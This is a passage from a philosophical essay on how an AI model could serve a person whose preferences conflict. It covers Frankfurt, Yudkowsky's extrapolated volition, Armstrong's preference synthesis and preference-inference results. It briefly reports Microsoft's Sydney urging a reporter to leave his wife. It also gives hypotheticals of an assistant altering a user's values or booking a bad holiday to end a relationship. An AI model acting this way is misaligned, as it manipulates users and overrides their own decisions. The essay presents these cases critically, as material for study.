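The argument against optimal satisfaction holds if Ruth's subsystems conflict as the table describes, if none of them has authority over the rest, and if they have not already settled on a compromise. Different rules then favour different lives, and the facts about her don't single out one rule. The word "optimal" can hide how limited this conclusion is. Economists following Amartya Sen distinguish an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, to which no alternative is better. Under the unanimity ranking, Ruth has no optimal life, but A, B and C are all maximal. (Some philosophers, following Ruth Chang, would say that they are on a par.)

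A machine can therefore still make clear mistakes about Ruth. Keeping her present job at lower pay is worse for every subsystem than keeping it at her current pay, so no choice of positive weights could make the pay cut the best option. Securing the pay cut for her would be a mistake even though her subsystems conflict.

A lottery between several lives can be better for every subsystem than a compromise that none of those lives beats on its own. Suppose a machine finds Ruth a part-time job in a nearby city (M), worth 4 to comfort, 4 to ambition and 5 to loyalty. None of A, B and C beats M for every subsystem, but an equal-chance lottery between them does, with an average value of 5 to comfort, about 4.7 to ambition and about 5.3 to loyalty. It follows that, whatever positive weights we choose, at least one of the three lives has a higher weighted total than M. If Ruth would accept a lottery,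 M is not Pareto-optimal. If she refuses to let chance decide, M is still maximal, and Nash bargaining with a fallback of 0 for each subsystem would rank it first, because each of the other lives leaves some subsystem with no gain.

How much a machine can rule out depends on how often the subsystems agree. With three subsystems, a pay cut or a pointless lawsuit is easy to exclude. With Steiner's ten thousand overlapping models of a person, almost any outcome might rank high under at least one model, and a strict unanimity ranking could leave nearly every pair of outcomes unranked. Pareto-optimality also does little to protect any particular subsystem. The job abroad is Pareto-optimal even though it has the lowest loyalty score of the three lives, and it would still be Pareto-optimal if that score were −1,000 instead of 0.

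## Whether one subsystem speaks for the whole person

If one of Ruth's subsystems had authority over the others, a machine could serve that one and treat the rest as obstacles, as a dentist works around a patient's urge to close his mouth. The obvious candidate is the part of her that thinks about what she wants, decides she ought to be asleep, and disapproves of her tapping.

### The unwilling addict

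Harry Frankfurt made the best-known case for siding with reflection in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He compares two addicts who both crave a drug and may also have some desire to abstain. The first, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire wins. The second, the unwilling addict, wants the desire to abstain to win. Frankfurt says, in a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, that this man can meaningfully claim that what moves him to take the drug is "a force other than his own".

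The difference lies in what Frankfurt calls second-order volitions. A first-order desire is for something like a drug or a night's sleep, and a second-order desire is about one's own desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might like to feel a craving, to understand his patients better, without wanting it to make him take the drug. Someone with a second-order volition wants a particular desire to move them to act. Ruth has one at ten to eleven, since she would rather act on her desire for sleep. An assistant that followed Frankfurt would look for that volition and help her fulfil it.

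But a second-order desire is still a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should speak for Ruth when her desire for another video does not. She may also have a third-order desire, such as to be less severe with herself about how she spends her evenings. If the highest-order desire always wins, the assistant has to keep asking about higher ones and may never reach a last one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* record two replies from Frankfurt. He first held that a person can make a "decisive commitment" to a desire, and later that the person need only be satisfied with a motive, meaning they feel no restlessness or resistance when it moves them.

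Satisfaction stops the regress, but people can reach it in bad ways. Someone who has tried and failed for twenty years to stop drinking may be too tired to mind any more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a family of theories, Frankfurt's among them, in which people govern themselves when their motives agree with their own point of view. On the strict version, an addict who doesn't object to his addiction governs himself even if he couldn't resist it, no matter how he came to feel that way. Ruth's assistant could therefore persuade her that late nights are part of her character, and once she stopped minding, she would count as governing herself even if it played videos until dawn.

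Rival theories close this gap by requiring that people be able to assess and revise their own attitudes, which indoctrination and manipulation prevent. The assistant would then need to know which influences on Ruth's thinking count as interference, and according to the encyclopedia entry, philosophers don't agree on that.

Philosophers disagree about which mental states make up a person's point of view. Gary Watson chose judgments about what is worth doing, and Michael Bratman added long-term plans. Such judgments and plans can conflict. Ruth might arrange most of her twenties around going abroad, then judge that joining the family firm is the most worthwhile thing she could do. Her plans and her judgment would then favor different choices, so her "reflective part" would consist of at least two parts.

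### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Reflection can also be wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach free territory, Huck's conscience troubles him. He has grown up believing that Jim is the property of Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and that helping Jim escape is theft. Huck decides to turn him in and paddles off to do it. Two armed men looking for runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, finds that he can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

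Jonathan Bennett discussed this scene in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck's arguments all support his conscience. He never works out a case against slavery, and only his feeling for Jim opposes his principles. Bennett thought people should use their sympathies to check their principles, but he did not think feeling should always win, since a parent has to hold a crying child still for an injection.

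Huck's conflict has the same structure as the unwilling addict's. Each disapproves of the desire that moves him and wants a different one to win. A machine that served second-order volitions would help the addict abstain and help Huck hand Jim over. We can tell that the first would be help and the second a disaster only because we know something about drugs and slavery that isn't part of the conflict's structure.

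A defender of Frankfurt could accept all this and still say that Huck's conscience spoke for Huck, and that it was lucky he ignored it. Nomy Arpaly's reading of the scene makes this harder to maintain. In her view, Huck has come to see, through days of talking to Jim, that Jim is a person much like himself, and his reluctance is a response to that fact even though he couldn't state it as a reason. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have argued that an action expresses the whole person to the extent that its motives fit with the rest of what the person believes and wants. By that measure, Huck's sympathy may represent him better than the rules he learned from the adults around him.

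In another of Arpaly's examples, one without great moral stakes, Emily has always judged that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. In the programme she becomes restless and sad. Her feelings respond to real signs that the work doesn't suit her, though she has never put those signs together into an argument. If she leaves on an impulse, she will think she was weak, but leaving may be the more rational choice given her own aims. Ruth's dread of the job abroad could be like this. Even her late-night video watching might be, if the hour before midnight is the only one in her day when nobody needs anything from her. An assistant that always sided with what Ruth wants at nine o'clock would lock her phone and never learn whether she had a good reason to watch.

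It would still be reasonable to give Ruth's reflective judgment more initial weight. At nine she predicts that she will be tired and sorry the next day, and if she is usually right, that supports her nine o'clock view. But her accuracy is evidence that she understands the consequences, and she may understand them just as well between ten and eleven.

### Directives that overrule a later refusal

In psychiatry, a self-binding directive lets a person in one state bind themselves in another. A person who is well consents in advance to hospital admission and treatment during a future crisis, even if they refuse at the time. People with bipolar disorder are the usual example, because they may refuse treatment during a manic episode and regret it once they recover. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that, unlike with most advance instructions, patients cannot revoke these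 directives in the circumstances they were written for. The patient and the treatment team write the directive together, and both sign it.

*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares three legal systems. Dutch law explicitly provides for the directives. A patient must be at least sixteen, and an independent physician must confirm that they are capable of making the decision. The document must state when treatment should start, what it should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. Obtaining legal authorisation to act on it can take more than four weeks, which is a long time in a manic episode. In 2023, German law did not let patients order their own involuntary treatment. England and Wales had no specific provision, though a patient's written request could inform the two doctors and the social worker who decide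 on admission. A Dutch interview study with the same main title reports that even in the Netherlands, few people have completed a directive since the law allowed it in 2008.

For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed the people such directives would bind. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the online survey, 77 per cent thought self-binding was a good idea. The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave in their own words. In this group, 82 per cent were in favour, 12 per cent against and 7 per cent undecided. Among those in favour, 89 per cent gave the same main reason, that illness distorts their thinking. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as avoiding harm. One person who already had such an arrangement wrote that it "gives back the power to me".

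The survey went to a charity's mailing list, and fewer than 6 per cent of recipients completed it. The question also began by telling them that some people think self-binding is a good idea. A bigger problem here is that most respondents were presumably well when they answered. The survey therefore mostly recorded the views of the selves who would do the binding, and heard little from people in the middle of an episode. Many respondents did know both sides from experience, however. About a third had been detained under mental health law, including 36 per cent of supporters of self-binding and 25 per cent of opponents, so forced treatment had not obviously turned people against self-binding.

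Some of the opponents defended the self that the directive would overrule. Two in five of them said that their thinking when ill is valid. One described being happy and productive when manic and making important life changes that would be impossible in hospital, but said psychiatrists see only destruction. That person seems to understand manic periods but value them differently from the doctors. Ethicists have also argued that a past self may lack the authority to bind a present one. However, Scholten and colleagues found that patients and professionals seldom raised this worry and talked more about practical problems, such as directives going out of date.

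The usual answer to the objection is that the present self has temporarily lost the capacity to decide. Most respondents to Gergel and colleagues' survey appeared to assume this. *Consent in flux*, a paper on brain implants, notes that medical directives generally do not bind a competent person who has changed their mind. A directive therefore has force because the later self's judgment has failed, not because the earlier self has a general right to command.

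Ruth is perfectly competent at ten to eleven, so psychiatric practice doesn't justify an assistant locking her phone against her will. The assistant could offer her something weaker to set up at nine, such as a lock that opens ten minutes after she asks. Psychiatric directives are also worth copying in one respect, because the patient writes the terms herself and nobody infers from her behaviour that she would like to be overruled.

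### Choices, parts or the whole

If reflection has no general authority, a machine needs another target. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) distinguish three targets that alignment proposals tend to adopt, often without saying so. They describe a person as made up of parts that want different things, a shared model of the world, and a procedure that turns those wants into actions.

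A machine can take as its target the output of that procedure, which is what the person actually does or asks for. Suppose you ask an assistant to make you more productive at work. It works out that you would get more done, at least for a while, if you stopped caring about friends, family, sport and art. It may understand that you don't really want this, but it serves your request, so the assistant sets about making you care less about them. Kulveit and Hadshar object that this target neglects whatever the procedure represents badly. They add that a capable learner will eventually model the parts behind the requests, and could then win more approval by changing those parts.

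The machine could instead serve the parts directly and settle their conflicts better than the person does. Suppose you ask for a nice place to go on holiday with your partner. The assistant simulates years of your inner dialogue and concludes that you stay with him only because you are afraid of living alone, that you could get over this fear by staying at a friend's, and that on reflection you would want to break up. So it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. The machine has discarded your own way of reaching decisions, which had produced a request for a holiday. It might be right about the relationship, but people still have good reason not to want a travel agent that acts on such conclusions.

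The remaining target is a model of the whole person, including the parts, the procedure and the picture of the world. The machine would then run this model with more time and computing power than a brain has. Kulveit and Hadshar object that nobody knows whether the parts would grow in proportion. Ruth's taste in videos leaves thousands of taps to learn from, whereas her loyalty to her parents might show in a few telephone calls a month. A machine that scaled up its model of her could end up understanding her taste in videos very well but having a distorted picture of her loyalty to her parents.

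Whether an AI has given a person what they want depends on how we define what they want. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Sydney declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and urged him to leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted a shocking story as well as a happy marriage, and he published the story and stayed married. Sydney therefore did rather well by some definitions of what he wanted, although most people saw its behavior as a plain failure.

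They think that appealing to meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences and how to settle conflicts between them, does not solve the problem, because the conflict recurs among the meta-preferences and there may be many stable ways to resolve it. Steiner replies in the comments that he accepts this. Many of the resolutions may be good, he says, so we need a process we trust rather than a uniquely right answer. Kulveit answers that he would trust people who deliberated in a sealed room for thousands of years, but not a series of language models that deliberated and decided how to train their successors. Their views are close on this point, since for both the result depends on whether we understand the process well enough to trust it.

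### What Ruth would want if she knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, proposed that a machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and act where the results agree. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. A helper who knows the diamond is in box B serves Fred better by giving him that box. Yudkowsky extends this idea from a single mistaken belief to everything that limits a person's judgment.

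The "coherent" in the title refers mainly to agreement between people, since Yudkowsky had humanity as a whole in mind. For Ruth, we have to ask whether one person's extrapolated wishes would cohere. Yudkowsky allows that they might not. He calls contradictions within them "muddle" and uses "spread" for cases where the extrapolation could have many different results.

More knowledge would settle some of Ruth's conflicts. If ambition favours the job abroad because it expects a promotion within two years, it may lose interest on learning that the company never promotes people from that office. Other conflicts would remain. Ruth could know exactly how interesting the job would be and how her parents would manage without her, and still not know how much each should count. Becoming "more the person she wishes she were" doesn't help either, because her subsystems wish for different people. Loyalty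 wants her to care less about her career, and ambition wants her to care less about what her parents think. The machine would have to know which subsystem to follow before it could extrapolate her.

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more general objection. Different ways of idealising a person may lead to different endpoints, depending on what the person learns, in what order, and who they become along the way. If Huck spent ten years among abolitionists, he would probably find principles to match his sympathy. If he spent them with learned defenders of slavery, he might become better at suppressing that sympathy. Both versions of Huck would know more and reason faster than the boy on the raft.

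It seems plausible that the second Huck must still have false beliefs, at least about Jim, and that a complete idealisation would therefore rule him out. This is less plausible for Ruth, who could arrive at the family firm by one route and the job abroad by another without believing anything false in either case. Carlsmith accepts that idealised versions of ourselves can be informative, but he thinks people must sometimes choose what to value, because no fact about their idealised selves will settle it.

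Yudkowsky's proposal still works fairly well when wishes fail to cohere. He wanted the process to require more agreement before steering people towards a particular future than before stopping them from doing something they would predictably regret. It would leave Ruth's choice of career alone, but might well intervene if she set out to sue her parents. However, nobody can run it in practice. Kulveit and Hadshar think it addresses the right problem but is far from anything an engineer could write as a training objective.

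### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher then at Oxford, set out to construct a target from the preferences people already have. He was wary of extrapolation because a series of steps can each look like an improvement and still end somewhere the person would find appalling at the start. His research agenda of 2019, *Synthesising a Human's Preferences into a Utility Function*, runs roughly as follows:

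1. Find the person's partial preferences. These are comparisons that somebody makes in a mental model of a situation, usually with most of the world held fixed, as when Ruth pictures herself tired at tomorrow's meeting and winces. The machine may also ask brief hypothetical questions that she has never considered but could easily answer.
2. Work out which features of the real world the mental models refer to.
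3. Sort the partial preferences into types, such as preferences about the world, about what kind of person to be, and about one's own preferences, and give each a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it.
4. Let the meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the others.
5. Combine everything into one utility function, and extend it to situations the person has never thought about.

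Armstrong starts from mental models partly because he and Sören Mindermann proved a theorem showing that behaviour alone reveals little about a person's preferences. In his method, unlike in Frankfurt's, a second-order preference changes how preferences are weighted but doesn't automatically win.

The designer decides how much a meta-preference changes the weights of partial preferences. Suppose Ruth's partial preferences give a weight of 6 to videos and 5 to sleep, and she has a meta-preference against caring so much about videos. If the meta-preference halves the weight on videos, sleep wins by 5 to 3. If it removes only a tenth, videos win by 5.4 to 5. Suppose Huck has the same numbers, with 6 for his sympathy for Jim, 5 for his duty to Miss Watson, and a meta-preference against the sympathy. Halving the sympathy would send Jim back into slavery and removing a tenth would protect him,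 so no single setting both gets Ruth to bed and protects Jim.

Real people have far more than three relevant preferences, and a full inventory of Huck's might contain so many moments of affection for Jim that no reasonable setting would outweigh them. But the result would then depend on how the machine counted moments, which raises the problem of weights again. Armstrong acknowledges that the synthesis involves many arbitrary choices, and he aims for a utility function that is adequate and avoids disaster, not the only correct one. By that standard, the method can succeed in giving Ruth's machine a ranking without having found what she really wants, and she could fairly question whether the ranking was hers.

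### Norms for the assistant's role

Several researchers have concluded that a person's preferences, however carefully processed, are the wrong target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in it should negotiate those standards. Under this proposal, a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would.

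They argue that developers already do something like this. Companies that train chatbots on human ratings usually ask the raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. The raters are judging how well the system does a job rather than reporting what they want for themselves.

A good assistant, on their account, knows that some choices are hard and some options may be impossible to compare. It would help Ruth understand each of her three possible lives and stay agnostic about which was best. Such an assistant suits a divided person better than a machine that has to pick a winner. The role also includes concern for others, so an assistant might refuse to help Huck turn Jim in, whatever Huck's conscience told him. It would then get Huck's case right without relying on his preferences, provided that Jim was among the people who negotiated the assistant's standards, since Missouri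 slaveholders would have written different ones.

This approach is harder to apply to Ruth's bedtime. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a good assistant respects a person's autonomy, and that the person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. At 10:50 p.m., the first standard seems to favour playing the video and the second, dimming the screen. Whoever writes the standards will have to decide which comes first, and that choice will determine how much Ruth's evening self counts.

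### Support for agreement between layers

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. They argue that interaction with AI systems inevitably changes all four, so designers should control how the preferences develop as well as whether a machine satisfies them. One of their constraints, inner coherence, limits how much conflict between layers may build up over time:

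J = Σ γᵗD(t) ≤ ε.

Here D(t) measures how far the layers disagree at time t, γ lets distant conflict count for less, and ε is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. The paper's example is a person who works for money to support a family, then works so much that the family suffers. A system could help this person revise the practical goal so that it serves the commitment again.

Suppose Ruth would watch videos with a probability of 0.9 if she followed her short-term wants and 0.1 if she followed her values. If we measure disagreement as the difference between these probabilities, it is 0.8 a night, or 4 over five nights without discounting. With a tolerance of 3, the assistant has to reduce the difference to 0.6 a night. It would satisfy the constraint equally well by making videos less tempting, which lowers the first probability to 0.7, or by making Ruth care less about sleep, which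 raises the second to 0.3.

Kanwal and Tran's other constraints help. A system may not shift somebody's preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline, may not increase their factual errors, and must leave them with a life they endorse when they look back. If the assistant had made Ruth indifferent to sleep, she might well endorse the result, so the limit on changing preferences provides most of the protection. That limit depends on the baseline. Compared with having no assistant, helping an addict to want the drug less is a large change in preferences, and Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable for such cases. They leave the tolerances, the baseline and even the division into layers for others to settle, and acknowledge that these choices involve value judgments.

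### Leaving hard choices to the person

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, has a different account of why Ruth's three lives are hard to rank. She thinks two options can be on a par, meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. Mozart is comparable with a hopeless sculptor, whom Chang calls Talentlessi, because Mozart was plainly the greater creative talent. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, running from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. It would be odd if one small improvement in talent made a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, although neither seems better and a slight improvement to one would not make him the better of the two. Critics reply that a series of small steps can cross a vague boundary, as when a man loses one hair at a time until he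 is bald.

Chang holds that when options are on a par, a person's existing reasons cannot decide between them, but the person can create a new one through commitment. If Ruth commits to the family firm, her commitment can give her most reason to join it. She doesn't discover that it was the best life for her all along. In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang applies the idea to AI and argues that machines should recognise hard choices and bring people in at that point.

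This view fits the argument about Ruth's career well. If no ranking of the three lives exists until she commits to one, a machine that chose for her would be making up an answer, and a machine that predicted her choice would be treating her decision as a fact that already existed. The view is also less demanding than extrapolation, because Ruth can commit without ideal knowledge.

But the proposal assumes that Ruth can commit as a whole person. She might commit to the family firm one month and to the job abroad the next. The assistant would have to decide whether the second commitment replaced the first or whether her ambition was only stronger that week. It could wait to see which commitment lasted, but the employer abroad may want an answer by Friday. The assistant also has to tell hard choices from easy ones to know when to step back. If it treats bedtime as a hard choice, it will ask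 her to commit, and her answer will depend a good deal on whether it asks at nine or at ten to eleven.

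## Learning divided preferences from behaviour

Whichever target a designer chooses, the machine needs evidence about the person, and most of that evidence will be behaviour. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant that thirty minutes of video a night is enough, and her phone shows that she watches for three hours. At least four explanations fit this record, and each recommends something different:

| Explanation | What the assistant should do |
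|---|---|
| Ruth wants three hours and says thirty minutes because it sounds better | Keep playing videos |
| Ruth wants thirty minutes but can't make herself stop | Help her stop after thirty minutes |
| One subsystem wants thirty minutes and does the talking, and another wants three hours and controls her thumb | Look for a compromise |
| Ruth wants thirty minutes and believes that is how long she watches | Show her a clock |

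More nights of the same data would not show which explanation is right, because all four predict that Ruth will say and do the same things tomorrow. The assistant has to infer both what she wants and how her wants lead to actions, but it observes only the actions.

### Any wants fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine this problem in its most general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. To make the machine's task as easy as possible, they assume that it is given what the person would do in every situation. The machine then has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour.

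Even with perfect knowledge of Ruth's behaviour, the machine can't rule out any reward function. Suppose somebody claims that Ruth cares only about learning Latin. The claim fits everything she does if we pair it with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs her actual behaviour. We would dismiss such a planner as absurd, but her behaviour doesn't rule it out.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other, less serious ambiguities. The unit of reward is arbitrary, as with any utility function, and some other ambiguities disappear once the machine has observed Ruth in enough different environments. More environments don't help here, because the machine can already predict what she would do in all of them.

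Armstrong and Mindermann show that the possible harm is large by applying an earlier result about corrupted rewards. The result implies that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall. If the worst policy could fall 100 points short of the best one for Ruth, every policy the machine could adopt would fall at least 50 points short under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

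Scientists often choose between hypotheses that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't rescue the machine. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. These three descriptions of Ruth are all very short by that measure:

- She wants nothing, and her planner outputs her actual behaviour regardless.
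- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does at each moment and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the highest reward.
- She gets −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the lowest reward.

Each of these three accounts of Ruth consists of a list of her behaviour plus a few lines of code. No account can be much shorter than that list, because running its planner and reward function reproduces the list. If the list takes a million bits and the extra code takes two hundred, a sensible account of Ruth could hardly be simpler than these three.

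A sensible account of somebody's wants and biases would probably be much longer. For example, people will pay different prices for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of each such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account would be longer but don't prove it, partly because nobody has precisely defined a sensible account.

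They do prove a result that needs no such definition. If we reverse both halves of any sensible account of Ruth, she wants the opposite of everything and always pursues the opposite of what she wants. The reversed account predicts the same behaviour, and in any ordinary programming language it is only slightly longer. A machine therefore can't use simplicity to determine even whether Ruth likes sleep or hates it.

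### Enough rankings explain any choices

Armstrong and Mindermann give each person one reward function. Allowing several rankings adds still more explanations of the same behaviour. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, asked how many rankings it takes to explain what somebody chooses from every possible menu, if each choice only has to come top in one of the rankings. No single ranking can explain one of their examples, a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs.

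Two rankings can explain the diner's orders, but they could also explain almost any others. One ranking puts steak first and chicken second, and the other puts frog's legs first and chicken second. If the diner orders steak or frog's legs, the ranking that starts with that dish explains the order. If the diner orders chicken when one of the other dishes is missing from the menu, the ranking that starts with the missing dish explains it, because chicken is next. The only order these rankings can't explain is chicken from the full menu. For a diner who ordered that, we could build two other rankings in the same way.

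The same construction explains any choices among N options with N − 1 rankings. Kalai and colleagues conclude that an explanation means less the more rankings it needs. They also prove that when there are many options, almost every pattern of choices needs all N − 1. For twenty options, their bound implies that fewer than one pattern in five hundred can be explained with fewer than nineteen rankings. If two rankings explained all of Ruth's choices among twenty evening activities, we would have good reason to take them seriously.

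However, the number of rankings isn't a count of subsystems. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, to avoid seeming greedy, follows one simple rule, but explaining her choices among sixteen slices takes four rankings. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the middle candidate on the left-right spectrum would take more than forty rankings if there were a hundred candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed considerations, which the voter balances every time, may explain this behaviour better. Their method assumes that a single ranking decides each choice, so it could badly overcount subsystems that compromise with each other.

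Models that allow compromise are very flexible too. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies people who choose by combining several utility functions in ways that depend on the options available. Under one more assumption, it finds that five utility functions per "mistake" are nearly always enough to account for a person's choices.

### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

People nevertheless guess each other's wants every day, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. The researchers call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A value-learning machine needs such assumptions too.

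Many designers assume noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often and make mistakes in no particular direction. A machine built on this assumption would infer from how Ruth spends her evenings that she wants about three hours of video. A machine built to assume that her calm statements are sincere and well informed would treat most of the three hours as a mistake. A designer could also have the machine count anything Ruth regrets the next morning as a mistake, but would then be assuming that her judgment is more reliable in the morning than in the evening.

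Knowing how somebody reaches a decision can also help reveal their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice and Bob at the end of a poker hand. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his manner that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Her call fits both of these opposite aims. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would know that she wanted the money.

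To use such evidence, we have to know what the parts of a mental process represent. The brain scans of people choosing between earlier and later payments presented the same difficulty.

Observation can test some of a machine's assumptions but not others. If a designer assumes that Ruth discounts rewards along Ainslie's curve, the machine can predict how her choices will change as a video gets closer in time, and her choices might not match the prediction. But if the designer also assumes that the choices she makes close to the video are the mistaken ones, no record of her choices could refute that assumption.

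### Inferring preferences from temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers people's preferences from their behaviour. It models each person as having one utility function, but allows for false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and random noise in their choices. People in the model can be sophisticated, meaning they foresee that temptations will get stronger at close range, or naive, meaning they don't. The program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise, given what somebody has done.

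Their main example is a choice of where to eat. The short route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. Each place provides utility on arrival and again one step later, and the second amount can be negative. Suppose the donut shop gives 10 and then −6, while the café gives 4 and then 8. The café is better in total, by 12 to 4. The person discounts by Ainslie's hyperbolic formula with k at 1 per step, so an amount three steps away counts for a quarter of its value. The donut shop is three steps from the start. The café is five steps away by the short route and six by a detour that avoids the donut shop.

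| | Donut shop | Café, short route | Café, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.30 | 4/6 + 8/7 = 1.81 | 4/7 + 8/8 = 1.57 |
| Value at the donut shop's door | 10/1 − 6/2 = 7.00 | 4/3 + 8/4 = 3.33 | |

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the short route and ends up eating donuts. Beth has the same utilities but knows she would do the same, so she values the short route at only 1.30 and takes the detour. Her extra step is strong evidence about what she wants, because somebody who simply preferred donuts would have no reason to walk further to avoid them.

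In one test, Evans and colleagues gave their program three episodes, in which somebody ate donuts twice and reached the café once by the longer route. A program that did not model temptation would infer a preference for donuts and treat the café visit as a random error. Their program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same episodes, 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The researchers present this as agreement between people and program, but an even split would also have been within the margin.

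Temptation was a less popular explanation when people knew nothing about earlier visits. Many then guessed that the walker didn't know about a nearer branch of the donut shop, or had set off for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The program also gave these explanations more weight than temptation. A machine that watched Ruth for a few evenings would have similar trouble telling whether she was giving in or had misjudged the time.

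Ruth's version of the detour would be leaving her phone in the kitchen at nine. If she sometimes did this, the assistant could largely rule out that she secretly wants three hours of video. It would still struggle to decide between weak self-control and conflicting subsystems. Evans and colleagues assume one utility function and a biased planner, which explains why she leaves the phone in the kitchen. But Shefrin and Thaler's planner would leave it there too, to keep it away from the doer. The accounts differ on whether Ruth loses anything that should count when she can't find the phone at eleven, and her behaviour doesn't settle that.

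Evans and colleagues tested their program by comparing its inferences with people's. This test is reasonable if people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple situations, but a program that passes it reproduces people's normative assumptions along with their skill. The researchers call finding another standard a priority.

### Recovering two systems from choices

Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, assume from the start that two systems make a person's choices. They use the common psychological labels of System 1 for fast, automatic thinking and System 2 for slow, deliberate thinking. On each occasion, System 2 is in control with probability α and picks the available option that it ranks highest. Otherwise System 1 picks at random, and each option's chance is proportional to its pull, w. The probability of choosing x from a menu is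 therefore

(1 − α) × w(x) / (total w of the menu), plus α if x is System 2's favourite on that menu.

If we know how often somebody chooses each option from every pair and every group of three, we can recover α, System 2's ranking and the relative pulls exactly. The result can be surprising, as one of Masatlioglu and Vu's examples shows. Suppose the options are four things Ruth might do at ten in the evening: read, watch videos, send messages or play a game. When there is one alternative to reading, she picks reading only 40 per cent of the time. When there are two, she picks reading about 31 per cent of the time and each alternative about 34 per cent, so reading ranks last by frequency.

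Adding messages to a choice between reading and videos raises the odds of reading against videos from 40:60 to 11:12. If System 1 made all the choices, the odds would stay the same, because both shares would fall in the same proportion. Reading loses proportionally less, so it must be getting some share that doesn't shrink as the menu grows, which means it is System 2's favourite.

The other numbers follow by arithmetic. Ruth chooses videos and messages equally often when reading is also available, so they have the same pull. When reading is unavailable, she chooses videos 60 per cent of the time and messages 40 per cent. System 2 must prefer videos to messages, and the 20-point gap must be its share, so α is 0.2. When Ruth chooses between reading and videos, System 2 accounts for 20 of reading's 40 percentage points. System 1 contributes the other 20 out of its 80, so reading has a third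 of the pull of videos. The model then predicts that if all four activities are available, Ruth will choose reading 28 per cent of the time and each of the others 24 per cent, making reading her most frequent choice even though it was her least frequent on every shorter menu.

Choice frequencies fit this model exactly when they meet five conditions:

- Every available option has some chance of being the one chosen.
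- The ranking that we infer from changes in the odds is complete and contains no cycles.
- Taking an option off a menu makes each remaining option more likely.
- Leaving System 2's favourite aside, an option's relative gain when a rival disappears is proportional to how often the person chose that rival. (The relative gain is the increase as a share of the option's new frequency.)
- If we remove each option in turn and note the relative gain of the lowest-ranked option that remains, the gains add up to 1. For reading, videos and messages, they are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7.

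These conditions make the theory much easier to refute than one that allows any number of rankings, but they are hard to check. Twenty activities form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the machine would have to observe Ruth choosing from each many times while her pulls and ranking stayed constant. If the pull of a video grows as it gets closer, her choice frequencies from the same menu can differ between nine and eleven.

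Even if Ruth's choices met all the conditions, they wouldn't establish that she has two systems. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula describes somebody who remembers which option is best with probability α and otherwise chooses haphazardly. It also describes somebody who sometimes follows a trusted recommendation. A reminder would help Ruth if she often forgets how much she enjoys reading, but it may do little if she is acting on impulse.

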